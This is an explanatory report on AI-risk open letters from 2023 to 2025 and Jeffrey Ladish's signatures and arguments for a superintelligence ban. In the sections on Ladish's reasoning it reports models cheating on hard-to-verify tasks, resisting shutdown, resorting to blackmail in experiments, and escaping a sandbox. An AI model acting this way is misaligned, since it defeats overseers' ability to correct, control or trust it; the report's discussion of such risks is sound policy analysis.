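# Open letters and public statements on AI risk signed or promoted by Jeffrey Ladish

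## What do the statements ask for, and who is Jeffrey Ladish?

Between 2023 and 2025, nonprofit organisations published several short statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and invited scientists, executives and public figures to sign them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction. In September 2025 a group of research and policy organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments. A month later the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, is connected to all three.

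Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks and whether people can keep the most capable systems under control. Before starting it, Ladish helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, through the consulting company Gordian, according to Ladish's website. An older university profile, Stanford's *Jeffrey Ladish*, adds a degree in evolutionary biology and research into the history of nuclear arms races and nuclear accidents, from which Ladish hoped to draw lessons for reducing the threat of biological weapons. Ladish also reports having advised the White House and the Department of Defense. SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), published by the organisers of a Singapore government conference on AI, repeats this, but its wording is so close to Ladish's own that it adds little independent confirmation.

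### What a short statement is for

On the page for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Center for AI Safety says it wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared that concern. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the same phrase about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence.

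In philosophy and game theory, common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Suppose half the researchers in a laboratory privately fear the technology they are building. Each may think the fear is unusual and keep quiet. An anonymous survey could correct that belief, but a researcher who reads it still cannot tell whether colleagues have read it or would stand by their answers in public. A published list of names does much to resolve both doubts.

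This purpose helps explain why the texts are so short. Every added clause gives somebody a reason not to sign, and a list of signatories with conspicuous absences is weaker evidence of a shared view. But a signature on a short text shows only that the signer agrees with what it says.

### From a six-month pause to 22 words

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an earlier and much more specific letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The letter also endorsed policies including new regulators, tracking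 of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover all AI research or products already on the market. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter contained no account of how anyone would verify a pause. Signing therefore meant endorsing a pause with a definite length and threshold, along with much diagnosis and policy, any part of which a person could reasonably reject. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that no executives of the major AI companies backed the letter.

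Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement affirm that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that advanced AI could kill everyone and that reducing this danger deserves comparable attention, but they need not believe that extinction is likely or near. The statement doesn't specify how the disaster would happen, who should prevent it or what they should do.

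The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the organisers had not wanted to push a long menu of interventions because doing so "dilutes the message". The Columbia Journalism Review, which quoted the remark, also explained the omission by saying that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement drew signatories that no pause letter could have attracted. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the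 world, and professors from Chinese universities. Signing was easy for a chief executive because it did not oblige any company to delay a product or cancel a training run.

### The charge of marketing

On the day of the release, the Los Angeles Times reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper compared those calls with the earlier conduct of social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then gained a say when legislators wrote the laws. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position.

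HeraldNet's *Comment*, an opinion column, described how such marketing would work. If a technology might one day wipe out humanity, a business customer will conclude that it must be powerful enough to transform a company today, and vague warnings let that customer imagine unlimited capabilities. As a precedent, the columnist said that DeepMind's founders had talked openly about existential danger when they raised money from venture capitalists more than a decade earlier.

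The center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding, and its press release did not address the companies' motives. In the release, Hendrycks argued for working on present and future harms together. He said that misinformation and malicious use need attention now, and that institutions should also be in place before graver risks arrive, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. This is a fair reply to people who regarded talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, but it does little to answer people who suspected self-interest.

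The list of signatories is a better defence against the charge of self-interest than the press release. Hinton had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, and the professors of climate science and nuclear policy who signed had no AI product to sell. Commercial advantage cannot explain their signatures, even if it explains some of the executives'. If some signatories were self-interested, we could not judge from that whether the danger is real.

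The suspicion has nonetheless persisted since the statement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many observers took it for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Marketing seems an unlikely motive, since the post admitted that Anthropic had no such plan.

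### A deadline without a list

The Global Call for AI Red Lines falls between the pause letter and the 2023 sentence in how specific it is. It sets governments a concrete task and a deadline but leaves the contents of the agreement open. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists the organisers as the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025.

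Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to settle on shared red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Examples on the campaign's website include bans on giving AI systems nuclear launch authority, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

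None of these binds a signatory. The organisers state that the campaign endorses no specific red line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. They outline how enforcement might work, with a treaty, national regulators and a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but caution that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Two people could sign in good faith and disagree about whether autonomous weapons belong on the list.

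Senior company staff signed on these terms, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai joined as an organisation. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page lists Ladish among the initial signatories, along with more than thirty employees of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Hubinger. The three chief executives who endorsed the 2023 sentence are not among the campaign's prominent names.

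### A conditional prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, is the most demanding of the three texts. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

By superintelligence the institute means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The accompanying press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), contains a looser definition, which requires only that a system outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. (The institute's website dates the release to March 2026, but the release describes the October launch.) A system that outperformed every human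 at most tasks but remained poor at some would be prohibited under the looser definition but might not be under the stricter one.

A signatory accepts that developers should not build superintelligence by default, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want to proceed. The statement leaves open who would impose the prohibition, how to detect violations, who decides that a scientific consensus is broad enough, and how to measure public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others had objected to this lack of detail, and that the writer Scott Alexander and others had defended statements of consensus as a way to get people to work out the details.

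Even signatories differ on what the statement asks for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the proposal in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Future of Life Institute titled its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The text supports both readings because it prohibits development until its conditions are met.

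As the demands grew stronger, the heads of the leading AI companies stopped signing. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whom the prohibition would bind, are not among the signatories whom the institute publicised. Its newsletter mentions two company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the stronger demand gained support across much of the political spectrum. Steve Bannon, the strategist allied with Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as did evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

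It also published a poll to show that the public supported its position. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, a report for Fortune, says the respondents were US adults. Of these, 64% agreed that developers should not build superintelligence until it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The press release gives neither the number of respondents nor the questions they answered. In describing the main result, Hardin writes of "scientific agreement" that superintelligence is safe, while Nolan writes of its being "provably safe", which is a much higher standard.

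Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes beyond the published figures. The 95% includes everyone who did not endorse unregulated development, and some of them may have had no opinion or wanted both regulation and a fast pace. The 64% is the relevant number, and it comes from a poll released by the campaign's own organiser.

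### How many people signed

Signature counts for these texts are easy to misquote because the lists kept growing. The launch figure for the one-sentence 2023 statement comes from a New York Times report that Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* reproduces.

| Text | Signatures | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | over 1,100 | 29 March 2023 | Fortune |
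| Pause letter | 31,810 | 3 August 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on AI Risk | over 350 | 30 May 2023 | Slashdot |
| Red lines call | over 200 people, 70 organisations | 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| Red lines call | over 300 people, 90 organisations | 30 July 2026 | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| Statement on Superintelligence | over 1,000 | 22 October 2025, morning | Nolan |
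| Statement on Superintelligence | over 15,000 | 22 October 2025, evening | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | about 65,000 | end of October 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 71,390 | 26 July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 | 3 August 2026 | Future of Life Institute |

The last two figures conflict. The lower one appeared on the statement's page and includes 5,000 signatures from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The higher one appeared in a sidebar on the pause letter's page. If both were accurate, the statement gained more than 62,000 signatures in eight days, after gaining about 6,000 in the previous nine months. The institute does not explain the difference on either page, and 71,390 is the safer number to cite.

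The totals also don't reliably show which statements have more support. The red lines organisers invite only people and organisations of significant standing and review each submission, while the Future of Life Institute asked all its newsletter readers to sign and share.

### What became of the requests by December 2026

The six-month pause never happened. When the extinction statement appeared, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that nobody had put the moratorium into effect. The laboratories went on to train far more capable systems than GPT-4. On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that some of the people building AI were calling for a pause, and warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls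 for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The 2023 letter had asked for a verifiable pause by all key actors for much the same reason.

Nobody can say whether the request in the extinction sentence has succeeded, because it included no test of success. The closest evidence is what officials have said. At the same press conference, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats facing the world, along with the climate crisis and inequality. That is close to the ranking the signatories wanted, but their sentence may not have been the reason he said it.

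The red lines call has the clearest test, which is whether governments agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In early December, with less than four weeks left, they had not. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable runs to late November 2027. A day later he told the Security Council that effective cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

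Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's example lines, had just stalled. On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks run by consensus, so any country can block a result.

The red lines organisers had set out a more modest path on their website than the agreement the signatories had asked for. By the end of 2026, they aimed for either the start of a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement from willing states to launch them. By July, the Global Call for AI Red Lines could report some groundwork, including engagement with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops at which the same six areas of risk kept coming up. Neither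 the resolution nor the statement had been confirmed by early December.

No government has enacted the prohibition on superintelligence. Participants at the Barbados summit urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, and Guterres asked for common baselines, evaluation methods and independent oversight. These proposals would regulate AI development while allowing it to continue.

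## Which statements did Ladish sign, and how did they help spread them?

The Center for AI Safety lists Ladish among the signatories of its 2023 sentence on extinction risk, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Ladish among its initial signatories. For the Statement on Superintelligence, the evidence comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and quoted Ladish as one of the "signers" in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ladish also seems to have signed the pause letter of March 2023, because the name appears in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the list on a blog unconnected with the organisers.

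| Statement | Evidence that Ladish signed | Kind of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | *List of Signatories in the Letter* | Third-party copy of a list | Probable |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Organisers' list | Confirmed |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Organisers' list | Confirmed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Mowshowitz, quoting a supportive post by Ladish | Another person's report | Probable |

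### The two confirmed signatures

The extinction statement lists Ladish as executive director of Palisade Research. The center labels most signatories "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and it puts Ladish in the second group.

Ladish probably signed after the launch. The Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, saved the Center for AI Safety's list on 31 May 2023, the day after the release. In that version, Antonio Dieguez comes right after Burda. On the later list, Ladish and Wainwright are between them. The page hid some names behind a "Show More" button, so Ladish could have been further down in May, but a later addition is the simpler explanation. The center evidently inserted new names throughout the list, because Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu, who are now near the top, are also missing from the May version.

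Ladish signed the extinction statement but was an initial signatory only of the red lines call. The call again lists Ladish as head of Palisade, in a group that includes the leaders of several other AI safety organisations, such as Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Jeremy Schlatter, a research engineer at Palisade, is on the general list. Ladish's and Schlatter's signatures do not commit Palisade itself, since the campaign counts organisations separately from individuals.

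Being listed among the initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines is also slightly better evidence that someone signed than being on the general list. The organisers reviewed submissions, but the general list still includes high-school students, several people who gave only a first name and at least two people who appear twice. The organisers had more reason to check the names they put forward first.

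### The Statement on Superintelligence

Mowshowitz wrote his article within days of the launch, when the statement had 32,214 signatures. He quoted the opening of a post by Ladish among what he called "comments by signers". In it, Ladish supports the statement and calls it "insane" to develop superintelligence under competitive pressure with anything like today's understanding.

The quoted passage does not mention signing. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, whom Mowshowitz quotes just before Ladish, wrote "I signed this statement". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also said he had signed. The only evidence we have that Ladish signed is the heading Mowshowitz chose.

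Mowshowitz may have used that heading loosely. He also put Don Beyer under it, a Democratic congressman who urged developers and policymakers to consider the danger raised by "these leading thinkers", which sounds more like an outsider's endorsement than a signatory's comment. But Mowshowitz signed the statement himself, follows the field closely, and was working from Ladish's post, which he quoted only in part, so he is probably right about Ladish. An entry on the Future of Life Institute's own list, or a sentence by Ladish saying he signed, would confirm this.

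### The pause letter

Entry 530 in the *List of Signatories in the Letter* reads "Jeffrey Ladish, Security Researcher". The name is uncommon, and the occupation matches his. Several neighbouring signatories also work on AI safety, including Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and David Dalrymple, then at Protocol Labs.

The copy has obvious faults. A block of four academics appears twice in the same order, eleven places apart, which suggests that somebody copied the list in overlapping sections. The description of Timothy Wirth, a retired US senator, also appears beside an unrelated person's name. Such mistakes can repeat a name or attach the wrong job to it, but they would not add Ladish to a list that did not already include him.

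A false signature is a more serious possibility. The *List of Signatories in the Letter* includes a supposed MIT doctoral student in pugilism, so at least one joke seems to have got through. Ladish's signature is probably real, because nothing in his entry is comic and pranksters have more reason to impersonate a celebrity than a security researcher. Readers can check it against the full list of signatories on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter.

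Ladish's views alone don't show whether he signed a particular statement. Mowshowitz, for example, believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he signed both the extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence. But he declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed. He now regrets having welcomed it at all, because critics have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, on the assumption that they all wanted a pause in 2023.

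If the blog's copy is accurate, that assumption is correct about Ladish, and Ladish made a demand that many signatories of the later texts never made.

Similarly, the Future of Life Institute has published several other letters that might appeal to somebody with Ladish's concerns, but his interest in these subjects is not evidence that he signed them. In October 2023, the institute joined the advocacy group Encode Justice in calling for three US policies to address current and future harms from AI. In February 2024, it joined The Elders in urging world leaders to act on existential threats, including ungoverned AI.

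### What a name on a list proves

The organisers of these statements check names before publishing them, but some checks are much stronger than others. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release on the extinction statement that it had verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". People who sign through its website receive a message asking them to confirm their address, and their names may take a little while to appear.

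The Future of Life Institute says that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its data vetting team. It calls a signature "verified" only if its staff have also been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared that they signed and the institute can link to the declaration.

Email confirmation shows that whoever submitted a name controls the email address given with it. This stops automated spam and catches mistyped addresses, but it does not stop an impostor who opens an account in another person's name. A human reviewer might notice an impostor, for instance if a well-known executive appears to have signed from a free email account. Personal contact is much harder to fake. The lists that include Ladish do not show which of these checks the organisers applied to his name.

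Impersonation is nevertheless unlikely for the two confirmed signatures. Separate organisations published Ladish's name with the same job title, alongside many people from the same small field, some of whom would probably notice a mistake and mention it. The Future of Life Institute's page for the pause letter also gives an address for anyone who finds their signature there in error.

Even a genuine signature shows little about how strongly a person agrees. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the Statement on Superintelligence although he would have written a different one, and both men wanted to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Kokotajlo thought the statement was basically common sense but said that much work remained before it could become a policy. Ladish could have signed any of these texts with similar reservations. The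 October 2025 post is better evidence of his opinions than any of the lists.

### How Ladish promoted the superintelligence statement

Ladish used part of the post to quote and explain the statement's definition of superintelligence. He wrote that it covers systems that can outthink people in persuasion, hacking, research and politics, as well as in mathematics and coding. The definition is a single clause in the statement, and a reader who knew AI mainly as a tool for writing software could easily have missed how much it includes.

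Mowshowitz then reprinted the opening in his newsletter, and his article also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Both the institute and Mowshowitz wanted the statement to create common knowledge. The reprint probably did more for that than Ladish's signature, since hardly anyone would notice one more name on a list that already had more than 32,000. Newsletter readers could see Ladish defending the statement in public alongside Harris and Soares, and could assume that thousands of other readers had seen it too.

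Most of those readers probably already followed the debate about AI risk, so the reprint is more likely to have strengthened agreement within that community than to have persuaded outsiders. We also cannot credit the post with any particular number of signatures. The total roughly doubled between Mowshowitz's count and the end of October, but the institute's appeal to its newsletter readers and press coverage of celebrity signatories could account for that.

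In the part of the post that Mowshowitz quoted, Ladish does not ask anyone to sign. He argues for the statement, which is a weaker form of promotion than recruiting signatories. Schlatter's signature on the red lines call doesn't show recruitment either, since a research engineer at Palisade could easily have heard about the campaign and signed without Ladish's encouragement.

There is no evidence that Ladish organised or drafted any of the four texts. Palisade is not among the organisations behind them. His early signature on the red lines call does not imply that he helped write it, since most of the people who had signed by launch day cannot have done so.

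## Why did Ladish support a prohibition on superintelligence, and does the argument hold?

The opening of Ladish's October 2025 post takes up only a few sentences, but it contains most of an argument:

1. Most leading AI researchers agree that superintelligence is possible.
2. Many AI companies are explicitly aiming for it.
3. Developing it under intense competitive pressure, with anything like today's understanding, "would be insane".
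4. The world should therefore prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

Ladish's support for the statement implies the last step, though he does not spell it out in the part of the post that Mowshowitz quoted. The skills he lists, such as persuasion and hacking, matter to the argument because people would need them to regain control of a system. Engineers could probably switch off a machine that was superhuman only at mathematics, but they might fail if it was better than they were at finding security holes and persuading their colleagues.

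Mowshowitz's quotation ends partway through that list, so Ladish may have gone on to defend the ban itself. He gave some of the missing reasoning in a 2026 interview.

### Is superintelligence possible, and is anyone trying to build it?

In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues. Assuming science continues undisrupted, respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

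This supports Ladish indirectly. The figures are a group forecast of timing, not a count of how many researchers think superintelligence is possible. But a group that mostly thought it impossible could hardly have forecast even odds by 2047.

The disagreements since then have mostly been about timing. Gizmodo reported that a panel of experts convened by the Forecasting Research Institute expected much slower progress than the companies had promised. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. But Dean Ball, the statement's best-known critic, accepts Ladish's premise. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years.

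The companies' aims are easier to establish. Meta has a division devoted to superintelligence, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called it "in sight". Another developer is named Safe Superintelligence. Not every company puts its goal so strongly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI that can do anything a human can do. That falls short of superintelligence, but Bensinger and colleagues expect such AI to lead to it quickly.

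Some people doing this work are uneasy about its pace. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that they were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Employees would have little reason to ask for outside help if their companies could easily slow down by themselves.

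### Would building it now be reckless?

Eight months before the statement, Ladish appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast to discuss how people might lose control of AI (*Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control (with Jeffrey Ladish)*, 2025). He explained his reasons at greater length in May 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. He said that current models did not seem to be scheming in any long-term sense or to have developed a drive to survive, and that he was happy to use them for work. But he worried that they kept cheating on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and cheated more as the tasks got harder.

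Developers can train a model to write working code because tests show whether the code works, but nobody can test whether a decision will turn out well for humanity over 20 or 50 years. Ladish argued that if models behave worst where checking is hardest, a powerful system would be least reliable on the questions we care about most. He also took little comfort in the good moral advice that models give, since training a system to say good things is very different from giving it good motives.

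Palisade's finding that some models resist shutdown, even when instructed to allow it, is secondary support for Ladish's argument. He attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks. He links it to the case for an international agreement only through the general point that developers do not understand their models' drives well enough.

All this is an extrapolation from weaker systems and could turn out wrong. Ladish himself cited progress by researchers at Anthropic, who had worked out much of why models resorted to blackmail in experiments and could see where in training the behaviour came from. He said developers needed exactly this kind of understanding, and he found it plausible that in five or ten years they would be ready to hand AI development over to AI systems.

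Events in the months after the interview supported his concern about control. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are not neutral, since they published a book of the same name on why superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the report of the sandbox breakout came from OpenAI.

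Specialists also doubt that present methods would work on much more capable AI. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is somewhat more hopeful. According to Reed's (2026) summary of his views, he thinks the companies' plans might work, but that we lack compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

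Ball is less worried. In a debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he said he had seen no persuasive account of the mechanism by which extinction would happen. He also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. The OpenAI breakout weakens his second point, because a model can escape even if the company decides not to release it.

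Ball is right that poor control of today's systems does not prove that superintelligence would kill everyone, but Ladish claims much less than that. Bensinger and colleagues describe current understanding in nearly the same words and conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome, whereas Ladish says only that going ahead would be insane. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify that word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, in a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. That is a large minority for a danger of this size, so Ladish's charge of recklessness is well supported.

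### From reckless to prohibited

Even if superintelligence would do great harm, Ladish still needs to show that somebody could enforce a ban on it and that a ban would work better than the alternatives. Heavy drinking did great harm in the United States in the 1910s, but that alone did not make Prohibition a good law.

The quoted part of his post doesn't cover either point, but he addressed both in the interview. He described the race as a coordination problem, in which Anthropic worries that if it holds back, OpenAI will go ahead. His solution is for the United States and China to know where the other's advanced chips are and roughly what they are being used for. The two countries could then agree to avoid full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. Companies could still make useful products and look for cures for cancer.

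The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described this as the only strategy Ladish really believes will work. Ladish himself was more modest, saying that most of his hope lay there. He thought the monitoring was technically quite feasible and that politics was the biggest obstacle.

Ladish's argument explains why voluntary restraint by one company would achieve little, and roughly how enforcement could work. But he did not say how inspectors would tell permitted research from forbidden research. The agreement he described also covers only one route to superintelligence, while the statement covers all of them.

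### Ball's case against a ban

Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

Ball's first objection is that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and any definition would cover systems that we want. He gave the example of an AI that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and is better than anybody at legal reasoning and coding. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and didn't expect it to pose the dangers Tegmark feared. He predicted that in practice regulators would allow the next generation of models and then ban the one after it because it seemed too scary.

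Ball then asked how anyone could meet the condition for lifting the ban. He argued that researchers cannot establish by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, and that they have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. If the law prevents this, the evidence may never be produced, but an exception for an approved group would give that group a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel of some kind", which Ball also considers dangerous. He also doubted that countries would cooperate enough to make a ban work.

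Ball told Scott Alexander that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition bothered him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

### Replies to Ball

Alexander defended such statements as a first step towards specific plans, disputed Ball's assumptions about the form a ban would take, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. That is a fair challenge, since anyone who rejects a ban because it would concentrate power should also consider how much power the first company to build superintelligence might have.

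Siméon Campos, who founded the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI, replied that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. He thought Ball had imagined a needlessly bad trade-off between centralisation and safety. Mowshowitz also supports the statement but, unlike Campos, thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

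Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which people made without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

In the debate, Tegmark gave a more practical answer, arguing that the law would not need to define superintelligence. It would list the harms society will not accept and require a company to convince independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them, as drug makers do with medicines. He cited nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

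Tegmark's version removes much of the difficulty with definitions and is easier to defend than the statement people signed, but it also changes the proposal. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. A panel of experts could approve an AI system without the broad scientific consensus or strong public buy-in that the statement requires.

Ball also objected to licensing. Aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and he could not see what the equivalent claims would be for a technology as general as AI. He also expected the regulator's remit to grow under political pressure, until established industries could use it to block models that threatened jobs. But he conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst risks, because the damages from a pandemic, for example, could far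 exceed what any company can pay.

He answered mainly that he prefers practical, incremental improvements. Mowshowitz welcomed such work but did not expect it to be enough, and saw no reason for it to displace statements like this one.

Other proposals fall between Ball's position and a ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the company employees who signed the July 2026 letter did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with outside support. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open, partly by building technology to verify possible agreements. A ban would require the same technology, so governments could start on it now, before settling the argument between Ball and Tegmark.

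### What would happen to a planned training run?

Suppose a company plans its largest training run yet, and its own researchers see a 5% chance that the run will produce superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence", but the company can honestly say it expects only a better product. If the ban applies only once a superintelligence exists, it will be too late to prevent its development.

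Mowshowitz reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He doesn't say whether a 5% chance is substantial. A company that wanted to proceed would also have an incentive to estimate the chance at 1%, or to reach the same result through several smaller steps.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid such estimates by regulating computing power. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, but smaller ones would not. The company's run would be illegal whatever its researchers believed. Repeating the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would also be illegal, because that run used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing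 models, but the treaty is still close to the overbroad ban that Ball predicted. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities.

| Version | What it forbids | Who decides | What would allow the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's reading | Actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence | Not specified | A strong case that going ahead is wise |
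| Tegmark's standards, in Shapira | Powerful systems whose developers have not shown that they are safe | Independent experts | Evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms |
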